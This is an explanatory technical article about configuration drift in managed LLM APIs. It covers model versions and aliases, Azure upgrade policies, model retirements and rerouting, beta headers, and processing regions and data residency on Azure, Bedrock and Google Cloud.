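# Configuration drift in managed LLM APIs: model versions, regions, safety settings and configuration snapshots

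## What is a managed LLM API, and which settings decide what it does?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next and picking among them. Its weights, a file of many billions of numbers, store what it learned in training. Many organisations use LLMs through a managed LLM API (application programming interface), a service that runs the model on the provider's machines. The customer's software sends text and a few settings over the network, and the service returns text. The provider keeps the weights and owns much of the system that shapes the answer.

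A managed API may involve two companies. The developer made the model, and the host runs the cloud service through which the customer reaches it. OpenAI is both when a customer calls it directly. When a customer uses an OpenAI model in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the host. The two roles are not always fully separate. InfoQ (2026) reported that even under an option named "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, remained the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs. Anthropic's automatic safeguards could also flag content for review by its own staff, which takes customer data outside Azure. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, divides the work further into three roles, all of which one company may hold: training and documenting the model, running the software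 that serves it, and supplying the machines and access controls.

### One request, layer by layer

A hypothetical clinic has an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions. When a patient types a question, the clinic's application adds its standing instructions and sends the request to the LLM API.

Each request needs a credential to identify the account. This can be an API key (a secret string) or a short-lived token, and OpenAI accepts either, according to its *API Overview*. The credential also determines which account settings apply. At OpenAI, a key belongs to a project and a project has a geography, according to an August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, so a team that swaps one key for another may also change the geography that applies to its requests.

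The request goes to an endpoint, which is a network address, and follows an API version, which is a dated specification of the format of requests and responses. The API version is easily confused with the model version, which is a particular set of weights. Microsoft tells its customers to consider both, and notes that a new model version does not always require a new API version. OpenAI, for example, gives its API version as 2020-10-01, though it released the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026.

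An API's behavior can also change within a single dated version. Anthropic preserves a version's existing input and output parameters, but it may add optional inputs, add values to the output and change the conditions for certain errors. Since August 2025, Microsoft has offered an interface to Azure's OpenAI service that has no dated version, and new objects may appear in its responses at any time.

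Next the service works out which model to run. The request names the model with a string called a model ID. Some IDs are pinned versions, which the provider promises will always refer to the same weights. Others are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently chooses. It may not be clear from the string which kind it is. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. An alias can also point to different versions on different hosts. In late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias `opus` in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, pointed to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and to Opus 4.6 on Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models.

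On Azure, the request instead names a deployment, which is the customer's own instance of a model. Each deployment has its own model version, region, capacity and filter settings, and an upgrade policy that determines whether and when the host moves it to a newer version. If the clinic called its deployment "patient-help", a programmer reading the code couldn't tell from that name which model answers.

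A router then sends the request to a data centre within the processing scope, which may be one region, a group of regions, or anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the default scope is "global", and a separate setting controls where the company stores data.

Filters screen the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before the service returns it. A guardrail is a filter that the customer can configure in the host's service. Microsoft builds one into its standard deployments. A sample response in Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* lists separate results for the prompt and the answer, each covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A provider classifier is similar, but the developer or host runs it and the customer cannot configure it. When a provider classifier flags a request, the service may refuse it or use fallback, in which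 a different model answers.

The model runs between the filters. For each position in the answer, its weights give a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling code picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the code picks a token other than the most likely one. Because the choice is random, identical requests can produce different answers, which makes it hard to tell a real change in the service from chance. Many models let the customer set the temperature, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom value, so OpenAI controls that part of the sampling. The routers, hardware, compilers and sampling code that turn fixed weights into answers are together called the serving stack.

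The last setting is logging, which does not alter the answer but determines what anyone can reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI advises customers to record the unique ID it attaches to each request. Developers also keep records, and sometimes require this. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 require 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise.

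The table sets out the usual division of control in late 2026. Individual hosts differ.

| Layer | Who can change it | Can the customer read the current value? | Does notice of a change normally come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Customer | Yes, in the account | The customer makes the change |
| Endpoint and API version | Customer chooses; developer or host extends and retires | Yes, in the code or a response header | For new versions, yes; for small additions, not always |
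| Model ID or deployment | Customer chooses the name; developer or host decides what an alias points to; host carries out automatic upgrades | On Azure, yes, by querying the deployment; for an alias, not always | Usually, for upgrades and retirements; for an alias, sometimes only once it has moved |
| Routing | Customer chooses the scope; host chooses the data centre | The scope, yes; the place that handled one request, only where the host reports it | Seldom, within the scope |
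| Guardrail, on input and output | Customer sets it; host maintains the filter behind it | The settings, yes; the filter's inner workings, no | The customer makes changes to settings; notice of the host's own changes varies |
| Provider classifier, on input and output | Developer or host | No, only its effects | Sometimes |
| Model weights | Developer; host chooses which weights to load | Only through the model version | Yes, when they arrive as a new version |
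| Sampling | Customer, where the model allows; developer or host for the code | Its own parameters, yes; the code, no | Seldom |
| Logging | Customer for its own logs; developer or host for theirs | Its own, yes; the provider's, through published terms | Usually |

Some OpenAI responses contain a `system_fingerprint` field, which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The value changes when the customer changes the request's parameters or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which OpenAI says may happen "a few times a year". Customers can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but not what.

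### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is a difference between the settings an organisation approved and those now in force. The idea is older than LLMs. System administrators compare their machines with a baseline. The *baseline configuration* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as a set of specifications that were formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time and can be changed only through change control. *Avoid Configuration Drift Through Effective Monitoring*, from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, attributes drift to software updates, ad hoc decisions, users changing settings, and new systems deployed in a hurry.

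The baseline for a managed LLM API is an approved configuration snapshot, a dated, machine-readable record of all the settings that affect the model's behaviour. (Providers also use "snapshot" to mean a model version.) An administrator who owns the machines can, at least in principle, inspect everything on them, but the customer of a managed API cannot, so it matters where a change took place.

The customer's own settings may change, for example when someone at the clinic loosens a guardrail, raises the temperature or points the application at another deployment. These changes leave traces in the customer's account, and comparing two configuration snapshots will reveal them if the snapshots are complete. In July 2026 OpenAI released an add-on for Terraform, a tool that keeps cloud settings in text files, and advertised it as a way to "detect and reconcile configuration drift". The add-on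 manages customer-side settings such as projects, users, roles, certificates and rate limits, so a report of no drift is not evidence about whether the model has changed.

A setting can also stay the same while the model it refers to changes. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and applications that used the alias received each new model without any edits. Automatic deployment upgrades and redirects have the same effect. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that from 8 October 2026 Google sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A configuration snapshot shows such a change only if it records both the model name and the version the name referred to when the snapshot was taken.

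The serving stack can also change without any change the customer can see in the model's name or settings. Anthropic guarantees the weights behind a model ID but not the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and it names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a stable model begins to behave differently. Providers sometimes tell customers about such changes, as OpenAI did when it repaired the image handling of two GPT-6 models in September 2026 without renaming them, but often they do not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, by requesting a single token and the probabilities behind it, and identified 37 suspected changes. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The study inferred the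 changes from statistics, and some may reflect new weights under an old name rather than changes to the serving stack. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a customer who sees different behaviour usually cannot tell whether it comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a new serving system or randomness. The practical remedy is a behavioural test, in which the customer repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts and checks whether the answers have changed.

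Facchini uses "product drift" for a name that now points to a different model and "version drift" for a change in how the same model is served. The second label is awkward because the version has not changed, but the distinction fits the providers' own documents well. Facchini coded 43 passages from six providers and found that they give dates for replacements and retirements but mostly cover serving changes with general, undated warnings.

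### Why drift is a matter of security and safety

Several of these layers are protective controls, so changes to them can affect safety as well as output quality. Quality failures, such as worse summaries or output in a format that a program doesn't expect, are at least noticeable. Microsoft describes filtering of harmful inputs and outputs, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), as part of the safety system that an AI platform must have. The model's readiness to refuse is another control, and it comes with the weights. Chishti and colleagues list weakened safety constraints among the possible effects of a silent update, along with more refusals of requests that the model used to accept. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) made information security an integral part of configuration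 management for US federal systems before any of those systems contained an LLM.

Suppose the clinic tests its assistant in March, using a pinned version of a model in a Swedish region, with a guardrail that blocks answers about methods of self-harm. The testers send several hundred difficult questions and get no harmful answers, so the clinic's safety officer approves the system. In September traffic grows, and an engineer adds a second deployment in another region, where the host offers only a newer version, but forgets to attach the guardrail. The application now splits its requests between the two deployments, so half of the patients use a system that the March test did not cover. Nobody complains, because patients see the same website and the newer model may well write better answers to most of their questions.

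The approval no longer covered what was running, even though nobody had attacked the clinic and no component had broken. Facchini makes this argument about fairness audits, which measure whether a model treats people differently by gender or origin. An audit result describes what one model identifier returned on a particular date, and nothing in the result shows when it has stopped being true. The same reasoning applies to a safety test.

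The interface through which requests are sent can also affect a model's behaviour. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* describes fine-tuned models (models trained further on chosen examples) that behaved differently when requests went through a newer OpenAI interface. Its explanation is a guess that the two interfaces wrap the same text in different hidden markers, and that the models tied what they learned to the old markers. If so, a team could evaluate a model, find it safe, and then change its behaviour through what looks like a routine software migration.

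Split control also slows the response to an incident. CoSAI describes what usually happens after a chatbot leaks personal data. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. CoSAI recommends naming exactly one accountable party for each component in advance. In the clinic's case, the missing guardrail is clearly the clinic's own fault. If the host had changed a default or the developer had changed a classifier, the clinic would first have to establish that something had changed.

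## What does pinning a model version fix, and for how long?

Pinning a model version fixes the model's weights but not the software that serves them, and it lasts only until the provider retires the version's ID. In late 2026, providers could retire an ID from eight weeks to more than two years after the model's release, and some then answered requests for the old ID with a different model. On Azure, the timing also depends on a setting that the customer may never have checked.

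### How each provider names versions

Anthropic changed its naming scheme with the Claude 4.6 generation. Earlier pinned versions end in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the same name without the date is an alias for the newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5. From the 4.6 generation on, the pinned version's name has no date. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that `claude-sonnet-4-6` moves to newer models. The company releases updated versions under new IDs and does not change the weights or configuration behind existing ones. A team that searches its code for undated IDs to find unpinned models will therefore find the newest pinned versions as well as the old aliases.

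The hosts use different IDs for the same version. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for models from several developers, the ID for that version of Sonnet 4.5 is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`. Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. For newer Claude models, Bedrock adds `anthropic.` before Anthropic's own name for the model. Some models also take a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, which relates to where requests are processed, not to the version. OpenAI's models follow the same pattern, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the ID as `openai.gpt-6-astra`. The version part of a Bedrock ID comes from the developer, so a customer needs to know the developer's naming rules to tell what it fixes.

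OpenAI's older models have both a dated name and a short one, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `gpt-5`. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, customers can lock in a version of a model, which the company calls a snapshot, so that its behaviour stays consistent. However, the only snapshot offered for that model is `gpt-5.6-sol`, which has no date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists `gpt-6-astra` as the "default snapshot". The word "default" leaves open whether OpenAI could later use the same name for a different snapshot. Anthropic explicitly answers this question for its own dateless IDs.

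OpenAI uses the names Sol, Terra and Luna for tiers with different balances of capability and cost. It reuses these names across generations, so `gpt-6-sol`, `gpt-6.1-sol` and `gpt-6.2-sol` are three different models. A name without a tier can be an alias. For example, OpenAI routes `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's changelog also uses "snapshot" for `chat-latest`, an alias for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, so the word alone does not show that a version is pinned.

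Google classes Gemini model names as stable, preview, latest or experimental. A stable name points to a specific model, but Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". Google gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview model. A "latest" alias switches to each new release in its model family, after two weeks' notice by email, and the new model may not be stable. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview model in January 2026 and to the stable `gemini-3.5-flash` in May.

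A date in a Google model name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April 2025, pointed it to a newer preview on 6 May and redirected it to `gemini-2.5-pro` on 26 June. A log that recorded only the ID would not distinguish these three models. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *model versions* distinguished more clearly between the alias `gemini-2.0-flash` and the version behind it, `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but Google's newer stable names have no such number.

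The table gives examples from the three developers.

| Developer | Names that refer to one version | Aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, `claude-sonnet-4-6` | `claude-sonnet-4-5` |
| OpenAI | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, `gpt-5.6-sol` | `gpt-5.6`, `chat-latest` |
| Google | `gemini-3.8-flash`, with the proviso "usually" | `gemini-flash-latest` |

### Azure's upgrade policies

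On Azure, customers choose a model version through a deployment's version setting, rather than through the model ID as on other platforms. The December 2025 text of Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three values for the upgrade policy, which is stored in the `versionUpgradeOption` property. Azure's web portal uses longer labels for the same choices. The "default version" in the table is the one Microsoft currently designates as standard for a model.

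| Code name | Label in the portal | When the default version changes | When the deployment's version retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | Upgrade once new default version becomes available | Azure upgrades the deployment within two weeks | Azure moves it to the current default |
| `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` | Once the current version expires | No change | Azure upgrades the deployment |
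| `NoAutoUpgrade` | Opt out of automatic model version upgrades | No change | The deployment returns errors |

If nobody has chosen an upgrade policy, the value is null, and Azure treats null as `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, so the deployment will change model on the retirement date. Azure's REST interface omits the property from its response when the value is null, which makes it easy to assume that the deployment won't be upgraded.

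Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. Deployments that follow the default then upgrade on an unspecified day within the next two weeks, so a customer may have only two weeks between the notice and the upgrade. Customers can start testing earlier by creating a separate deployment of the new version as soon as Microsoft releases it. Microsoft recommends automatic upgrades for early testing and suggests choosing a specific version once an application depends on the model. It emails retirement notices to the owners and contributors of the Azure subscription, who may not be the people responsible for the application's safety.

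In the public cloud, Azure upgrades a deployment even if the new version is not yet available in its region. Microsoft's engineers install the version there as part of the upgrade, so customers who want to test it beforehand have to do so in another region. In Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft does not automatically upgrade a deployment if the new version is unavailable in the same region and deployment type. Two deployments with identical policies, one in each cloud, can therefore end up on different versions.

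Automatic upgrades apply only to standard deployments. Provisioned deployments, for which the customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity, change versions only when the customer migrates them. The customer can either create a second deployment and gradually shift traffic to it, or change the model in place. With an in-place change, the deployment keeps its name and size while Azure moves the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes, during which answers may come from either version.

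An in-place migration can replace one model with another. In Microsoft's sample, a deployment named `gpt-4o-ptu-deployment` runs GPT-4o mini after the migration. The sample also lists the deployment's policy as `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, although it is a provisioned deployment and automatic upgrades don't apply to it. Anyone checking an account therefore needs to read both the deployment type and the policy.

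### One deployment from release to retirement

Suppose the clinic's deployment, "patient-help", is a standard one in the public cloud. On 2 March the clinic approves version A of a model and deploys it. Microsoft releases version B on 4 May and announces on 1 June that B will become the default on 15 June. Version C becomes the default on 5 October, again after two weeks' notice, and Microsoft retires version A on 1 December. The dates are invented, but the intervals follow Microsoft's rules.

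| Event | `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, or no policy chosen | `NoAutoUpgrade` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: clinic deploys A | A | A | A |
| 4 May: Microsoft releases B | A | A | A |
| 15 June: B becomes the default | B by 29 June | A | A |
| 5 October: C becomes the default | C by 19 October | A | A |
| 1 December: A retires | C | C | Errors |

With `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`, the assistant changes twice during the year, on days Azure picks. The clinic can go back to version A if the new version causes trouble, but only until 1 December.

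`OnceCurrentVersionExpired` gives nine months without a version change and then the largest jump. The assistant goes straight from A to C, so a safety test of B in the summer would not cover what patients use in December. Microsoft's descriptions of this upgrade differ slightly. *Working with models* describes a move to the default version at retirement, while Microsoft's page on model versions describes a move to the "next available version", which might be B. The clinic would be wise to check the deployed version on the day of the upgrade.

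With `NoAutoUpgrade`, the assistant stops answering on 1 December and stays down until someone selects a supported version. The outage is obvious, though, and no patient receives an answer from an untested model.

If the clinic's deployment were in Azure Government and neither B nor C had reached its region, it would remain on A in October under any of the policies. Microsoft does not explain what would happen to that deployment on 1 December.

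### What happens when a model retires

When a pinned version retires, Azure customers can choose between errors and an automatic upgrade. On other platforms, the provider usually decides, and it may instead keep accepting the old ID but route requests to a different model.

Once an OpenAI model reaches its shutdown date, the company's standard API returns an error for any request to it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or programming. It may shut down a preview model with two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's schedule doesn't always match these promises. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027, and it gave no reason for the shorter period.

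Switching from a dated model name to the short name does not delay the shutdown. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would remain available longer than the dated version of the same model, and whether moving to the short name was a safe way to migrate. By late 2026, OpenAI's schedule listed both names for shutdown on 11 December. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 has also changed. A reply in the thread gave it as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI now recommends `gpt-6.1-sol`, so a customer who prepared early may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer suggests. A program can track shutdown dates by requesting OpenAI's list of models and reading the optional `shutdown_date` field for each one.

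Retirement dates also differ between hosts. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled a calendar from the providers' pages on 13 November, listed 30 November 2026 as the tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but noted that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models. Dates can differ even between one company's services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that Google's Gemini API documentation listed no shutdown date for that model, while Google Cloud's listed 20 October 2026. According to Google Cloud, requests for retired models on its platform typically return a 404 error.

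Cloudflare, which runs AI models on its own network, announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* that from 30 May 2026 it would reroute requests for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to the newer and more expensive Kimi K2.6. Customers who missed the announcement would have received answers from another model and a higher bill, with no error to alert them. The announcement also listed 17 other models for deprecation without naming successors, so a single host can treat deprecated models differently.

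Google more often reroutes requests to a different model. Its *Gemini deprecations*, in the 1 June 2026 version, defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely. Yet when Google shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` in March, it pointed the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October, it began sending Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to 3.8 Flash and `gemini-3.5-flash` requests to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google had used `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name and, as of June, had announced no shutdown date for it.

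Google changed its plans for Gemini 2.5 several times in 2026. In June it gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Before that date, customers reported on Google's forum that 2.5 Flash was returning 404 errors (*Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*). On 18 September Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users, but said they were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice.

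That notice reportedly came six weeks later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the deprecation of both models under 2 November. From 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` would go to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and those for `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`. TecAdmin's calendar gives the same routing. Both accounts are second-hand, but Google's own notes confirm that it treated two newer models this way in October.

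If the reports are right, the replacements belong to different tiers as well as different generations. Google described 2.5 Pro as its most advanced 2.5 model for complex tasks, whereas its Flash models are designed more for speed and price. In June it had recommended a Pro model as the replacement. TecAdmin told readers their code would keep working, but the announcement that Releasebot reproduces warns of breaking changes. The newer models no longer accept sampling parameters, such as temperature, or a partly written answer to continue. An application that relied on either would need new code, and the customer would pay the new model's rates.

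The table compares how long several IDs kept their original model. For OpenAI and Anthropic the starting dates come from the IDs themselves.

| Model ID | From | Until | Time | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | Errors |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | Errors |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | September 2025 | 30 November 2026, tentatively | 14 months | Errors |
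| `gemini-2.5-pro` | June 2025 | 1 December 2026, reportedly | 17 months | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Under 5 months | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Newer Google models may not last any longer. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model. According to Releasebot, Google will send Argon's requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after the release. The two models share a request format and a price per token, but Carbon can use more tokens for reasoning, which may make answers slower and more expensive.

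### What API versions and beta headers fix

An API version can look much like a model version, but it fixes only the format of requests and responses. One of Microsoft's sample requests for configuring a deployment has `api-version=2025-06-01` in the address and model version `0613` in the body. Updating the model version changes which weights the deployment uses, while updating the API version changes how the customer's software communicates with Azure's management service.

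Pinning a model does not protect an application from changes to the interface. In December 2025, Google renamed a field for counting reasoning tokens in its Interactions API, one of its interfaces to Gemini, which then had the undated version label `v1beta`. In May 2026, Google announced a larger change to the format of requests and responses and planned to remove the old format 33 days later. OpenAI shut down its entire Assistants API on 26 August 2026, and any application still using it had to move to another interface, whatever model it had pinned.

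A new model can also change how an existing interface works. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it changed how its Responses API handles the top-level `instructions` field for those models. Developers use this field for standing instructions, which may include safety rules, so a programmer who edits only the model ID may change both the weights and how the API handles those rules.

A beta header is a line of settings, sent with a request, that switches on a feature the provider is still developing. Its name often contains a date, which fixes the rules for that one feature. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two headers for fallback, `server-side-fallback-2026-06-01` and `server-side-fallback-2026-07-01`, which differ in how they handle one kind of request.

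Suppose the clinic sends its questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the fallback, and uses a reasoning setting called `between_tools` that only Sonnet 5.5 accepts. With the June header, the API rejects the request before either model runs because the fallback doesn't accept that setting, even if the question is harmless and Sonnet 5.5 would have answered it. The clinic can avoid this by giving Sonnet 5 its own reasoning setting.

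With the July header, the API accepts the request unchanged. If Sonnet 5.5 declines to answer, Sonnet 5 answers instead, with reasoning switched off. A programmer might update the header just to clear the error, and ordinary questions would then work as intended. The switch to Sonnet 5 would affect only patients whose questions Sonnet 5.5 declined, so a test without such questions would not show it.

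## Where is a request processed, and what changes with the region?

The region in an endpoint's address is where the host receives a request, but the model may run somewhere else. Where it can run depends on the processing scope, which customers set through a deployment type on Azure, a prefix on the model ID on Amazon Bedrock, or the choice of endpoint on Google Cloud. On all three, the widest setting allows processing around the world. The region also affects which model versions a customer can use and, on Bedrock, where Amazon stores the prompts it keeps to check for abuse.

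A cloud region is a group of data centres, such as Sweden Central. The router may send a request to another region with more spare capacity, but the answer comes back through the address the application called, so the address doesn't show where the model ran. Mitterlehner (2025), a customer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, asked whether choosing Sweden Central for OpenAI's o3-mini guaranteed that all processing would happen there. A Microsoft moderator replied that a `DataZoneStandard` deployment would process the data within the EU data zone, which covers several countries.

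Hosts make separate promises about storage and processing. Stored data includes uploaded files and saved conversations. Processing, which providers also call inference, means running the model on a prompt. An organisation can keep all its stored data in Sweden while a model running in Italy processes its prompts.

### Azure's deployment types

On Azure, the deployment type determines where requests can be processed and how the customer pays. Each type has a product code (SKU) that appears in the deployment's settings. The table shows Microsoft's codes as of June 2026 and its processing promises as of September 2026.

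| Scope | SKU codes | Where the model may run |
|---|---|---|
| Global | `GlobalStandard`, `GlobalProvisionedManaged`, `GlobalBatch` | Any Azure region |
| Data zone | `DataZoneStandard`, `DataZoneProvisionedManaged`, `DataZoneBatch` | Anywhere in the chosen zone: US, EU or Asia-Pacific |
| Regional | `Standard`, `ProvisionedManaged` | The customer's Azure geography |
| Developer, for testing fine-tuned models | `DeveloperTier` | Any Azure region |

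The code `Standard` on its own means a regional deployment, but people also use "standard" for any deployment that charges per token, including global ones. An approval document should therefore give the exact code. Microsoft also offers instant access, a preview feature that lets customers call a model by name without creating a deployment. Those requests may run in any Azure region, and because there is no deployment, a reviewer has no SKU code to check.

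Microsoft promises to keep stored data in the geography the customer chose, even when processing is global. A geography is Microsoft's term for an area, often a country, that contains one or more regions. Developer deployments are an exception and have no residency guarantee.

For regional deployments, too, Microsoft promises only to process requests within the geography. In June 2026, its description of deployment types still promised processing in the deployment's own region. *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes an August version that promises only the geography and allows requests to move between regions inside it. Microsoft's privacy documentation had already described regional processing this way in May. A request sent to the Tokyo area may therefore run in Osaka.

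Microsoft's EU data zone originally covered regions in EU member states, according to the company's *Enterprise trust in Azure OpenAI Service strengthened with Data Zones*. By May 2026 it included regions in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, as well as Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members. Microsoft may add more regions "without prior notice" if they are within its EU Data Boundary, the wider area covered by its European data commitments.

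Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about where requests are processed. The privacy documentation of May 2026 still described processing in EU member nations only, and Hamamoto found similar wording on another Microsoft page in September. A lawyer who relied on either could approve a narrower area than the one in use. A configuration snapshot wouldn't reveal the expansion beyond EU member nations, because the code was `DataZoneStandard` before and after, so the customer would also have to save a dated copy of Microsoft's list of countries.

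Microsoft made the Asia-Pacific data zone generally available on 9 July 2026. Its scope is less precise than that of the other two zones because Microsoft's wording, as Hamamoto quotes it, allows processing in "any Asia Pacific nation" without listing them. Customers can create data zone deployments in five regions, in Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, but Microsoft does not say that processing stays within those five. It can add regions to this zone without notice, too.

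Hamamoto, at the Japanese AI company TIMEWELL, describes an IT manager who wrote in an internal approval document that choosing the data zone kept the company's data in Japan. After reading Microsoft's text, the manager withdrew the document, corrected the explanation and got the same configuration approved.

A wider scope gives customers more capacity and earlier access to new models, but it doesn't necessarily protect them from an outage. Microsoft warns that an outage in the primary region of a Global Standard or Data Zone Standard deployment affects all traffic first routed there.

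### Amazon Bedrock's inference profiles

Bedrock sets the scope through an inference profile, a named list of regions where it may run a particular model. The customer supplies the profile's ID in place of the model ID. A prefix such as `us.`, `eu.` or `apac.` marks a geographic profile, and `global.` marks one that covers all of AWS's commercial regions. In AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the source region is the region that receives the request, and a destination region is any region that may run the model.

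The regions where a request can run may depend on where it was called from, even when the profile ID is the same. A request to Claude 3 Haiku's `us.` profile could run in Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon if called from Ohio, but only in Northern Virginia or Oregon if called from Oregon. The prefix also doesn't always match the customer's country. In April 2026 AWS let customers in central Canada call the `us.` profile for Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models, and the request could run in Canada or any of three US regions.

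AWS promises that the destination list of a geographic profile will never change. To add regions, it may create a new profile, but requests go there only after the customer adopts the new ID. An approval of an `eu.` profile therefore continues to cover the same regions, unlike an approval of Azure's EU data zone. AWS's global profiles expand as it adds commercial regions.

An account can't use some AWS regions until the customer enables them. This restriction does not apply to inference profiles, so Bedrock can send a prompt to a destination region that the customer has never enabled. Customers can block regions with organisation-wide rules, but if the rules block any of a profile's destination regions, the request fails, even when the others remain open. To see all the destination regions before approving a profile, a customer can send a `GetInferenceProfile` request from the source region.

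### Where hosts keep prompts for abuse checks

In June 2026, AWS changed its promise about where it stores data. Early that month, AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* stated that data was stored only in the source region, even if AWS processed a prompt elsewhere. By mid-June, AWS had added "by default" and an exception: if it keeps prompts and answers for abuse detection, it stores them in the destination region. AWS also extended its warning about regions the customer has not enabled, which in April mentioned only routing, to add that it may store prompts and answers there.

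The exception applies only to two groups of models, according to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS keeps OpenAI models' traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, except for four models with openly available weights. It keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* adds Claude Fable 5.2 to the models that require this. Some customers can obtain an exemption. AWS does not share the stored text with the models' developers.

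A customer who calls Fable 5.2 from Frankfurt through a global profile may have a month of prompts stored in regions on several continents. With a geographic profile, the prompts are stored only in regions on that profile's fixed list.

Bedrock's retention setting also applies to one region at a time. With the mode `none`, Bedrock stores nothing and rejects requests to models that require retention. The Fable models need the mode `aws_review`, which permits review by AWS staff. A region the customer hasn't configured uses each model's default. If a company sets `none` in Frankfurt and later adds Ireland as a second source region without copying the setting, Bedrock may accept and store a request in Ireland that it would have rejected in Frankfurt. This doesn't affect older Claude models, because they don't require retention in either region.

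For the models it sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's, Microsoft keeps prompts selected for human review in the customer's geography, even for global and data zone deployments. For deployments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the Microsoft employees who review the prompts are also in that area. A company that moves a global application from Azure to Bedrock could find its reviewed prompts stored in new places, though both services describe the processing as "global".

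### Google's endpoints

Google Cloud sets the scope through the address itself, and the table gives an example of each kind of endpoint.

| Endpoint | Example address | Where the model may run |
|---|---|---|
| Global | `aiplatform.googleapis.com` | Anywhere in the world |
| Multi-region | `aiplatform.eu.rep.googleapis.com` | Within the US or the EU, depending on the address |
| Regional | `asia-northeast1-aiplatform.googleapis.com` | Within the region's country or wider jurisdiction, if Google makes that commitment for the model |

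Google Cloud warns customers that they "can't control or know" which region will process a request sent to the global endpoint. As on Azure, stored data stays in the location the customer selected, whichever endpoint the application calls.

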